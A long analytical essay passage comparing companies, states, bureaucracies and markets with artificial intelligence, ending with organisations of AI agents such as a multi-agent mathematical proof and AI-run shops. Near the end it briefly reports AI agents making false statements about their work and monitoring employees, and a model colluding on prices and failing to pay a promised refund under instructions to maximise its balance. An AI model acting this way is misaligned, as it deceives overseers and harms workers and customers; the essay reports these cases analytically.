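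An AI might be able to pull far ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky imagines two AI projects, one two months ahead of the other. If the leading AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, it gets the equivalent of about 167 years of thinking before its rival reaches the point where it started. He accepts that the size of the advantage depends on how much ability the extra thinking produces, which nobody knows. The AI could also copy itself as many times as its computers allowed, and the copies would cooperate perfectly, unlike new employees, who have to explain things to each other in words.

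Yudkowsky's comparison is weakest on strategy. He thinks companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee, and often worse than their chief executives. His evidence is that outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, and that a company's share price often falls as soon as it announces something foolish. He also mentions internal *prediction markets*, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, and the odds serve as a forecast. Very few companies have tried them, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

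The comparison with the cleverest employee relies partly on hindsight. In a company of 50,000 people, almost every decision that turned out badly will have had opponents, and many of them will have been right by luck. Showing that the company was a worse strategist than its best employee would require identifying that employee in advance and tracking their advice for years. It is still reasonable to doubt that companies are much better at strategy than the people who run them, since a chief executive can't choose a plan whose merits nobody in the company can see.

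Companies can therefore do more work than individuals, of more kinds and for longer, but they aren't faster, and their best ideas probably aren't much better. Calling that superintelligence requires a much weaker definition than Bostrom's, which excludes every existing company. But companies are still very capable, and an agent can do great harm without being superintelligent.

### Whether anyone controls a large firm

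In *Emergences*, the computer scientist and inventor Danny Hillis (2019) described companies and nation states as superintelligences that have developed goals of their own. He said that they do not exactly serve their founders, shareholders, employees or customers, and that no individual can control them. He derived the last point from the *law of requisite variety*, which was formulated by W. Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist who had also written about amplifying intelligence.

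Variety, in this law, is the number of different states that something can be in. Suppose a ship can meet eight different currents, and with the rudder in any one position, each current carries the ship to a different place. A pilot who never moved the rudder could end up in any of eight places. With two rudder positions, the pilot can at best bring the currents together in pairs, which leaves four places. To reach the same place every time, the pilot would need eight positions. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula:

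$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

Here *V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and *V*(*E*) is the variety left in what the regulator is trying to keep steady. *K* is *buffering*, the variety that disappears without anyone acting. If we measure variety as the number of doublings, starting from one, needed to reach the number of states, the eight currents have a variety of 3 and the two rudder positions a variety of 1. At least 2 therefore remains, which means four places. A sea wall that halved the number of currents would make *K* equal to 1, and the pilot could then reduce the four places to two.

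Hillis used a stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as many possible states as whatever it controls. A company contains thousands of people, each about as complicated as its chief executive, so it must have far more states than the chief executive. He concluded that no individual can control a company.

The conclusion doesn't follow. This version ignores buffering, and Principia Cybernetica Web gives a counterexample to a similar claim. A bacterium looking for food can only make more random movements or fewer, yet it copes with a very complicated environment. Similarly, much of what goes wrong in a company gets fixed before the chief executive hears about it. Hillis also counts the wrong thing, because Ashby's law concerns the results a controller cares about, not every detail of what it controls. A conductor has far fewer states than an orchestra of eighty people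 and can't direct a violinist's every finger movement, but still decides how fast they play. A chief executive can likewise close a factory without planning every detail of the closure.

The correct version of the law supports the more modest claim that a chief executive's control is incomplete. One person's attention is limited, so if an executive tries to control a great many things at once, some of them will vary in ways the executive doesn't want. Delegating helps, but the executive then depends on managers who may have other aims. This fits Hillis's observation that heads of state constantly express frustration when people imagine they can solve any problem. But incomplete control doesn't show that the company has goals of its own, since things without goals, such as a drifting ship, can also go where nobody decided to send them.

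When Hillis presented his argument, the psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that people's lives had improved while these organisations were growing, with better health and fewer accidents. She saw no principle requiring the goals of corporations to be misaligned with ours. Average life expectancy worldwide has risen from around 30 years in 1800 to more than 70 today. Some of this gain came from sewers and vaccines that governments paid for, and from laws that companies opposed. But Hillis counted governments among his superintelligences too, so the gain still weighs against a general claim that such organisations frustrate human goals.

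Hillis answered that it was "a matter of power balance". People can still influence what companies do, but he feared that technology was helping companies coordinate and gather resources more than it was helping individuals influence those companies. He had also written, in the earlier essay *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), that organisations continue to serve us, though imperfectly, and that we couldn't feed seven billion people without them.

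Gopnik's evidence for optimism fits two explanations. Companies may have served people because their goals mostly match people's, in which case more powerful companies would probably do more good. Or they may have served people because customers could go elsewhere, workers could strike and voters could demand new laws, in which case the benefits depend on people keeping that power. Both are probably true to some extent, but anyone who wants to extend her optimism to AI needs to know which matters more, because a superintelligent AI might not need customers, workers or voters.

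### Tobacco companies

American cigarette makers are a good test of how far a company's goals can diverge from people's. They knew their product was killing their customers, historians have their internal documents, and a court examined their conduct in detail.

Proctor, in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*, describes what the cigarette companies knew and when. In 1953 Claude Teague, a researcher at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the evidence for its managers and reported that studies of patients were confirming the link between smoking and lung cancer. The American Tobacco Company secretly ran animal experiments to learn whether the tobacco or the paper caused cancer, and found that it was the tobacco. In December 1953, after experiments on mice had made headlines and cigarette makers' shares had fallen sharply, the heads of the largest companies met at the Plaza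 Hotel in Manhattan. They planned a campaign of advertisements, press releases and friendly research to persuade the public that it was still an open question whether smoking caused cancer.

The campaign largely worked. Americans were soon smoking as much as before, and cigarette sales in the United States kept growing until 1982. In 1973 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, hired market researchers to test a film about smoking and health. Before seeing it, 74.9% of viewers agreed that smoking causes lung cancer, and afterwards only 57.1% did. Yudkowsky says companies have some advanced abilities because people staff them, including the ability to model people's psychology and deceive them, and the tobacco campaign seems a clear example of this.

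Proctor estimates that about one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked. Manufacturers make about a penny of profit on each cigarette, so they earn about $10,000 for each death. Profits reported in *Harmful Marketing* give almost the same figure. The six largest manufacturers made more than $62 billion in 2015, when Proctor's rule predicts about 6 million deaths worldwide. Proctor concludes that a human life is worth about $10,000 to a cigarette manufacturer. That figure is an upper limit, because a company that accepts a death in return for $10,000 might value the life at anything from nothing to nearly that much.

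The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) found that they had broken the law against racketeering by running a scheme to defraud smokers. She wrote that they sold lethal products "with a single-minded focus on their financial success", as quoted in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Ten Years Ago, a Federal Judge Found Tobacco Companies Lied* (2016). She also found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted. But she ruled that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less dangerous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

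The cigarette companies came about as close to being paperclip maximisers as any documented company has. They didn't want their customers to die. One research director remarked in 1953 how wonderful it would be to produce the first cancer-free cigarette and what that would do to the competition. The companies would have sold a safe product if it had been as profitable, but they protected their sales when the evidence of harm threatened to reduce them.

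The case is also evidence against Chiang's view that companies lack insight and need a wake-up call. The tobacco companies had one in 1953. Their researchers understood the problem, their managers read the reports, and the companies used this knowledge to plan a better defence. To act differently, they would have needed a reason to care about the harm, which more insight would not have given them.

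It is less clear that the goals belonged to the companies and not to the people in them. Shareholders received the profits and executives received good salaries, so greed may explain most of what happened. *The UFAI among us* suggests a way to tell the difference. An employee called Joe wants Joe to have more money, while Apple acts as if it wants Apple to have more money. If Joe were using the company for himself, it would give the money to Joe. A reader replied that "money for Apple" just means money for Apple's shareholders. The reply seems strong in the tobacco case, because the deception served the owners very well. To show that a company has its own goals, one would want an example of it doing something bad for its owners, managers and staff alike.

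Yudkowsky thinks companies rarely behave like that. Even tobacco companies, he says, consist of people who might refuse to be turned into paperclips. Executives also face personal risks that the company does not. If a firm had a rival's chief executive murdered, it might gain market share, but the people who arranged the murder could go to prison. A paperclip maximiser has no members who would refuse or who could be sent to prison.

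These protections did little for smokers. The executives weren't risking their own lives unless they smoked, and their customers were mostly strangers who would fall ill about 25 years later. Kessler was hearing a civil case, so she could not send anyone to prison. She also could not make the companies pay for programmes to help smokers quit, because an appeals court had ruled out penalties for past conduct, as CNN (2006) reported. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, which appeared in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. The first came 64 years after the meeting at the Plaza Hotel. Human members are therefore a poor safeguard against slow harm to other people, though they are a good one against sudden harm that would include them.

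The tobacco industry is a famous case because it is so extreme, which makes it a poor guide to companies in general. Proctor calls the cigarette the deadliest artefact in the history of civilisation and puts twentieth-century deaths from smoking at about 100 million. Most companies make money by selling things that do their customers more good than harm, and a bakery that poisoned people would soon close. But tobacco shows that a company's goals can diverge very far from people's when its product is addictive and the harm takes decades to appear, even though the company is not superintelligent.

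Part of the safeguard Yudkowsky describes may also be weakening. Hillis observed that employees used to be able to ignore a company policy that was unkind or made no sense. This is getting harder because companies now build their policies into software, so staff often can't make an exception even when they want to.

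## States, bureaucracies and markets as artificial intelligences

A company becomes a little more like a machine when its staff can't override its software. People compared states with machines long before software existed. Thomas Hobbes began *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of strong government, by asking why we shouldn't say that a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, has "an artificial life". He then called the state "an artificial man", with officials as its joints, reward and punishment as its nerves, advisers as its memory, and fairness and law as its reason and will.

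The politics professor David Runciman took up this idea in his book *The Handover* (2023). In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), a conversation about the book with the journalist Helen Lewis, he said that the first line of Hobbes's *Leviathan* calls the state a robot. That is a loose paraphrase, because Hobbes used the word "automata" for things like watches and called the state a man. Hobbes also described the sovereign as the state's soul, and he preferred the sovereign to be a king, in which case a natural person makes the state's most important decisions. Hobbes is therefore a better authority for calling the state artificial than for calling it an artificial intelligence.

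Runciman claims that states and companies are impersonal machines. They outlive the people in them, carry out decisions on an enormous scale, and follow rules to turn inputs such as votes into outputs. He thinks this has made people safer and richer, because rule by individuals tends to be corrupt and dangerous. But he says that states and companies control the four things most likely to destroy us: AI weapons, climate change, engineered disease and nuclear war. Smith writes in *Cyborgs Old & New* that Runciman also regards states and companies as our best means of restraining AI. The Kirkus review of *The Handover* quotes his caution that they are "both like and unlike AIs".

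One of Runciman's examples shows how companies differ from artificial intelligence better than it shows how they resemble it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman said this was a bit like being fired by ChatGPT, because the decision came out of the company's strange internal structure. Altman was back five days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Unlike a computer, which doesn't need its components' consent, the company could keep to its decision only as long as people were willing to go along with it.

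The mathematician Norbert Wiener had allowed for this in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954 edition). He described government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood", but only where they use people as cogs and not as responsible human beings. OpenAI's staff were not acting as cogs that week. An official who must apply a rule without asking whether it makes sense comes closer. Wiener warned that both these organisations and ordinary machines can be dangerously literal, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, which grants a couple's wish for £200 as compensation for the death of their son.

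### Danzig's three intelligences

*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig 2022), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, makes the fullest case for putting all three in one class. Richard Danzig, a lawyer and former US Navy Secretary, thought that people make AI look stranger than it is by comparing it only with an individual human mind. He preferred to compare it with bureaucracies and markets, two older inventions that also handle more information than one mind can.

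Machines, bureaucracies and markets all begin by reducing the world to a narrow set of standard inputs. An image-recognition program receives pixels, a benefits office receives completed forms, and a market receives offers to buy and sell. They then find patterns in these inputs, or check whether a case fits a pattern, without identifying what causes the patterns. Danzig illustrated the difference with astronomy. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses but didn't know why, and Isaac Newton explained it about two-thirds of a century later. Danzig thinks that markets, junior officials and *deep learning* (training many-layered neural networks on data) all do work like Kepler's, and that only people can explain patterns as Newton did.

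This reduction makes the systems fast and consistent, but unable to account for anything the inputs leave out. If a form has no box for an applicant's unusual circumstances, the office won't consider them. Danzig thought people resent this more than not knowing how the system works. Callers stuck in an automated telephone menu want it to understand their problem and rarely want an explanation of the software.

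He also described differences between the three, which the table summarises.

| | Markets | Bureaucracies | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual way of getting information | Rewarding people who act on what they know | Ordering people to supply it | Scavenging it from elsewhere, or simulating it |
| Information they accept | Almost anything, including selfish guesses | Only what is officially on the record | Data in a digital format |
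| Whether people can predict the results | Hardly, and a predictable market would be pointless | They should be able to | Often not, even if they designed the system |

A storm should be able to change the price of wheat, but not a decision about somebody's disability benefit. Danzig thought modern societies work better because they have both markets and bureaucracies and can choose between them. He expected machines to change both, and noted that computers already initiated about three-quarters of American stock trades.

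Danzig noted that people once found markets and bureaucracies unnatural and inhuman but mostly stopped saying so as they got used to them, and he expected the same with AI. But adjusting to markets took centuries and was often agonising, and AI is spreading much faster. New rules have tended to follow disasters. The United States created its stock market regulator after the crash of 1929 and tightened its rules after the financial crisis of 2008. Danzig therefore urged governments to train the lawyers, auditors and inspectors who will oversee AI before they need them. He described current priorities as tons of investment for the technology, pounds for training its users and ounces for training its regulators.

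Danzig's most original advice was to supervise AI systems like junior officials. Engineers usually test a machine against a specification, approve it, and then check mainly for wear. An organisation keeps reviewing a junior official's work after hiring them, and extends or withdraws responsibilities based on experience. Danzig thought AI needs this continuing review because it changes and will meet situations that no test anticipated.

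This is good advice, and it suits today's AI agents even better than the systems of 2022. But a clerk with a good ten-year record is still the same person, whereas a developer may replace a model within months, and the old model's record is only weak evidence about the new one. Every copy of a model can also make the same mistake at once, while a careless clerk affects only their own cases. An agency can, however, test a model on thousands of invented cases before it handles a real one. Danzig also wanted people to share some decisions with machines, expecting the two together to do better than either alone, but the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled are evidence against that expectation.

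Danzig's claim that only people understand causes is harder to defend now. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, checked that they were real, and drafted repairs. Repairing a flaw requires working out what causes it, so Danzig's three systems now have less in common than he thought.

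The claim was doubtful about markets too. A trader who hears that a mine has flooded works out how this will affect the supply of metal, and buys. The price then reflects reasoning about causes, though a trader did the reasoning. Danzig replied to a version of this objection in an endnote. He argued that human parts don't make a market any less artificial, just as shoes are artificial even though one person makes them and another wears them. But the objection concerns the market's intelligence, not its artificiality. Unlike the shoemaker and the wearer, who aren't part of the shoe, traders are part of the market and seem to do its thinking.

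### What a price can work out

The best reason to think that a market adds something to its traders' thinking comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's example of a tin shortage in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for it. Hayek pointed out that the people who use tin don't need to know which happened, only that tin costs more.

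As an example with invented figures, suppose mines produce 100 tonnes of tin a year and the price is $20 a kilo. The table shows how much each group of buyers wants, the most they would pay, and how much they buy.

| Buyer | Tonnes wanted | Highest price they would pay | Bought at first | Bought after a 30-tonne mine closes | Bought if a new user appears instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solder makers | 40 | $50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
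| Can makers | 40 | $30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Toy makers | 20 | $22 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| New user | 30 | $60 | – | – | 30 |
| **Price per kilo** | | | **$20** | **$30** | **$30** |

When the mine closes, buyers compete for the remaining 70 tonnes. The toy makers give up once the price passes $22, but the other two groups still want 80 tonnes. The price rises to $30, where some can makers switch to another material. If the mine stays open and a new user appears, the price also rises to $30, and the existing buyers make the same savings. Nobody has to compare solder with toys or even know that both industries use tin. The makers of the substitutes then face higher demand and adjust in turn, so the effect spreads through the economy.

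Hayek called this a "marvel". A single mind with all the information could conceivably have found the same answer, but he thought no such mind exists, because much of the information is local knowledge that never appears in statistics. For example, the can makers know which of their factories could switch to another material, and nobody else needs to know this.

The market has therefore solved a problem that none of the participants had stated. But it ranks uses by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. If the toy makers' customers were rich and the solder were for hospitals in a poor country, the tin might go to the toy makers because they could pay more.

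It isn't clear that such a market is artificial. Danzig called markets inventions, but Hayek said that people stumbled upon the price system rather than designing it. They can both be right about different markets. The European Union passed a law to create its market in permits to emit carbon dioxide. Nobody planned the worldwide tin trade, though exchanges have since written rules for parts of it. The wide definition would probably include the carbon market, and would include the tin trade only if those rules count as deliberately altering it.

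### Computing without goals

Danzig described markets as "mindless and purposeless" but still counted them as intelligent. He applied the word to things that take in information, process it in a way that is hard to follow, and produce something more valuable. He thought the difficulty matters because people dismiss a process they fully understand as "just computation". One odd consequence is that a language model would stop being intelligent if researchers fully explained how it works, even though its answers would not change.

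Legg and Hutter's definition avoids this problem by measuring success at achieving goals, but it is doubtful that a market qualifies under it, because something can reach a predictable outcome without having a goal. The tin market sends tin to whoever will pay most, but a marble in a bowl also ends up at the lowest point, and it has no goal of getting there.

In 1890 the psychologist William James suggested a way to tell the difference. If someone puts a card between a magnet and some iron filings, the filings press against the card and stay there. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs over it. A market behaves more like the filings. When a government fixes rents below the market level, there is a shortage of flats. Landlords may find ways round the law, but each does so for their own profit, not to help the market match tenants with flats. A finance ministry behaves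 more like Romeo. If people avoid a tax by exploiting a gap in the law, the ministry's officials draft a new law to close it, and they do so to raise revenue for the ministry, not for themselves.

Slee (2023), in *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, observes that ant colonies farm, build roads and fight wars without any central decision-maker, and that each colony acts in its own interest. The lack of a central decision-maker therefore doesn't rule out treating a market as an artificial intelligence. The problem is that traders, unlike ants in a colony, work for themselves and often against one another.

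Hillis counted nation states among his superintelligences, but the parts of a government can work against each other. A well-run ministry is often a clearer example of an agent than the government it belongs to. Until 2010, for example, the European Union subsidised tobacco farming while also paying for campaigns against smoking. Together these policies don't make sense as the work of an agent with a goal, though each does by itself.

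Instrumental convergence applies only to things that have goals, so the difference between markets and ministries matters for safety. A market can do serious harm, as the mortgage market did in 2008, but it has no goals, so it won't hide plans from a regulator or try to prevent its own closure. The people who make money from it may do both. A ministry might do so as an organisation, for instance by exaggerating its successes to protect its budget. AI safety researchers who want to learn about deception and resistance to control should therefore study ministries before markets.

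### AI models as social technologies

Most writers who compare institutions with AI extend the idea of AI to institutions. For example, DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems, while accepting that they aren't AI in the sense of neural networks. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, instead argue that large AI models belong with markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents.

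Their argument begins with how institutions summarise information. A price, an election result and a figure for national income each summarise what millions of people know or want. These summaries are *lossy*, meaning that they leave out details nobody can recover from them. They are useful because they are much simpler than what they summarise, but people who rely on them can miss what they omit. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that watched a few main indicators before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market.

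They argue that a large language model does the same to written culture. Developers train it on an enormous body of human text to estimate which words are likely to follow which. People can use the model to reorganise what others have written, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Farrell and colleagues compare the chatbot, which seems like a person, to story characters such as Peter Rabbit, whom we enjoy treating as agents while knowing that they aren't real.

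In Farrell and colleagues' account, agents do more than this. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models when new evidence arrives, and come up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues thought that large models lack these abilities and that making them bigger would not help. They thought that the models tend to invent facts because they have no conception of truth. They accepted that an artificial system could in principle have these abilities, but thought that all existing systems were very far from having them.

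They wanted to change what people argue about. If AI models are like markets and printing presses, we should ask who will gain from them, whether they will make culture more uniform, and which new institutions could limit the damage, as libel law did for print. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi repeated the case in *AI as social technology* in May 2026, and complained that Vinge's science fiction of the 1990s still shapes the debate. They called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

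### Models that work for days on their own

The obvious reply is that AI systems now do most of the things on that list of what agents do. Genewein and colleagues were not answering Farrell, but they give relevant examples. In one, an AI system translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. This work involves perceiving, acting, building a model and correcting it, because the system has to read the existing code, form a view of what it does, write and run a new version, and revise that view when the new version fails. Another example is a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. No library could have supplied this proof, because nobody had written it before.

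Farrell and colleagues could answer that the knowledge still came from people, since the system learned programming from code that people wrote. That is true, but human programmers learn in much the same way, and we don't call them a social technology. Farrell and colleagues could also say that a separate program often catches the errors, for example by checking a proof line by line, so the model itself still has no conception of truth. That may be right about the model, but the model and the checker together can tell a valid proof from an invalid one without a person's help. Which part notices the mistakes doesn't matter much to whether the combined system is an agent.

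Their best remaining point is that the system formed no new goals of its own. Somebody told it to translate the program, and it chose only the steps. Whether this disqualifies it as an agent depends on how much an agent has to choose for itself. An employee who carries out a manager's project for two weeks is clearly an agent, though the employee also had goals before taking the job. List's account of agency does not require an agent to invent its own aims.

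The comparison with bureaucracies also works against Farrell and colleagues' conclusion. A ministry is a clear example of a social technology, and it reduces people to categories as they describe. It can also have goals and pursue them when someone gets in its way. So even if AI models are social technologies, they could also be agents. The comparison would count against agency only if all social technologies were like markets.

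Some of the confusion comes from using one name for both a trained model and a system that uses it to act. A trained model that nobody is running is a file of numbers that, like a library, stores information but does not act. When developers connect it to tools and let it choose one action after another until it finishes a task, the resulting system behaves like an agent. Farrell and colleagues were mostly describing the file and the first chatbots that companies built on it, and their claims about those were reasonable.

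Their questions about culture and power remain important even if they were wrong about agents. They point out that models tend to be more accurate about what was common in their training data than about what was rare, which could make culture more uniform. An AI agent that sends someone's job applications decides which employers to send them to, but it may still write every letter in the style of thousands of earlier ones.

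## Organisations of AI agents and firms run by AI

Developers can also connect many AI agents and divide a job among them, which is now an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a version in which a lead agent splits up a task, such as studying a large program, and passes the parts to other agents that work at the same time. The result is an organisation whose members are all software, so it counts as artificial intelligence even under the narrow definition. The usual reason for denying that a company is an AI is that people do its thinking, and that doesn't apply here.

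Firms that use AI agents make it harder to separate companies from AI. Suppose an insurance firm with a hundred employees replaces one of them with an AI agent every month. After a little over eight years, software does all the firm's thinking, but the firm still has the same name, customers and procedures. No single replacement turned it into an AI. A defender of the narrow definition can accept this, since many useful words have vague boundaries, but can no longer treat "organisation" and "AI" as separate categories.

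### How 10,000 agents solved a problem about fluids

The proof about fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues mention came from an organisation of this kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a flow that starts smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which no real fluid can do. In September 2026 a group of AI agents proved that the equations allow this. In the agents' solution, a smooth outside force acts on a still fluid and creates a vortex, which spirals inwards and stretches, spinning faster and faster while its energy stays finite.

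OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how people and agents divided the work. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers set agents to work on several famous open problems, in groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They told some groups to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down, so no group had to guess first which was true.

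Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to share each group's most useful findings with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that software could check line by line.

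The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If the successful group sent them all, each agent sent about three an hour. The agents wrote about 130 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models produce, or about 48,000 tokens (roughly 36,000 words) for every message sent. They therefore seem to have done most of their work alone and reported to one another only occasionally.

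The whole effort, including the other problems, used about 300 billion tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that these tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million, which roughly fits the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

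People did the work of senior managers by choosing the problems, noticing that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and moving the agents to it. Quanta Magazine reported that the agents also relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Two other researchers had been using the same strategy on related problems with the help of OpenAI's products. OpenAI thought it unlikely that data from these two researchers' work had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out.

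It is hard to tell how much the organisation added to its members' ability. OpenAI was using a new model far better than its predecessors, and did not report giving a single agent the same problem and amount of computing. The same doubt applies to the World Team's chess game.

### Shops and cafés

AI agents have done much worse at running small businesses. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost.

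Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius got a newer model, better tools and two AI colleagues. One was a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was needed for financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the full price of an item. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

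The shop started to make money, though Anthropic suspected that this happened despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses. On some nights they chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agreed, and neither noticed that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

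The other colleague, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other merchandise. It was more useful, probably because it had a separate job. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. This helped more than adding a boss, at least when the boss was a copy of Claudius. It is unclear from the trial how much the extra agents helped overall, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period.

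Andon Labs then opened larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna interviewed and hired staff. It also made false statements about what it had done, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake, according to the OECD's incident summary, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that the shop was losing money fast by September. A Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona, was also unprofitable in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and its computing costs matched or exceeded its takings on many days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't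 turn a profit* (2026).

In a shorter test, Andon Labs had three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had bank accounts, could create other agents to help them, and got no human help. The table adds up the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
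|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending very little. But this test lasted only 77 hours, and few businesses run by people make a profit in their first three days. The shop and the café have been open for months, so they are better evidence, though the same company set up both.

A likely reason agents can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't sell coffee is that recognising the best idea is difficult, as Miles saw in human teams. Software can check a proof, but whoever runs a shop learns whether an idea was good only after customers respond, and even then may not know why sales fell.

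### Groups and single agents compared

In the simplest group, copies of one model vote on an answer. According to course slides from Stanford (2026), Google's older model Minerva scored 33.6% on a set of mathematics problems, and 50.3% when researchers took the most common of its many answers to each problem. But the score stopped rising before 100 answers per problem, probably because more votes can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes.

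Agents that divide a job also have to communicate, which uses computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with four kinds of group, testing 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Groups and single agents had the same tools and token budget. In financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at once, a group with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Using a group also tended to improve results little, or make them worse, on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

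Groups of AI agents look better when they can use more computing. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several assistants beat a single agent by 90% on its internal test of research tasks, but such groups used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI's Noam Brown proposes measuring how AI systems' performance changes with the amount of computing they use. That would help show whether a group does better because of how it is organised or because it uses more computing.

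Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues (2026) compared an AI consultancy and an AI software team with single agents on 12 tasks. The groups achieved the business goals better, but their solutions were less ethical, even though developers had trained the underlying models to behave well. One possible explanation is that when agents divide a job, each knows less about its purpose. An agent that only writes the advertisement for a loan may never learn that the customers can't afford it. Twelve tasks in two invented workplaces are not much evidence, but human firms have the same problem, as the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster showed.

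### What changes when the members are AI

Human companies are limited because their members are slow and cannot be copied, and because communication takes time and effort. Members with a conscience also restrain some companies.

AI agents largely remove the limit on speed. They don't sleep, and 88 hours is only about two working weeks for a mathematician. But deliveries, customers and courts take as long as before, so the gain is much larger in mathematics than in retail.

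The limit on copying also disappears, apart from the cost of computing. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least three-quarters each year. If that continued for ten years, the cost would fall to about a millionth of its current level, and a project like the $6.5 million Navier–Stokes effort would cost about $6. They accept that the trend may slow and more advanced models may need much more computing.

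Communication gets easier but still uses tokens. One agent can instantly send another a complete record of its work, but the other agent has to read it, which leaves fewer tokens for the task. This is partly why the groups in Kim's experiment did badly at planning.

Conscience is the hardest to predict, because it depends on how developers train the model and what instructions it gets. Claudius was too generous for a shopkeeper, and Anthropic attributed this to its training to be helpful. But in a simulation that Andon Labs ran in early 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed prices with rival sellers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

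People's consciences also vary. In a firm with thousands of employees, somebody is likely to object to a terrible plan, and may tell the police or a newspaper. If ten thousand copies of one model have the same instructions and information, they will probably either all object or all go along with it. This could make an AI company safer than a human one if its developers trained the model well, since a dishonest manager would have no unscrupulous employee to recruit. But if they trained it badly, nobody inside the company would stop a terrible plan.

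### One superintelligence or many agents

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They list large groups of AI agents as one of four routes to it, along with making existing kinds of AI bigger, inventing new kinds, and having AI improve itself. Several of these could happen at once. By this standard, a company of AI agents could be superintelligent, but a large human company can't be, because a superintelligence has to be more capable than such companies.

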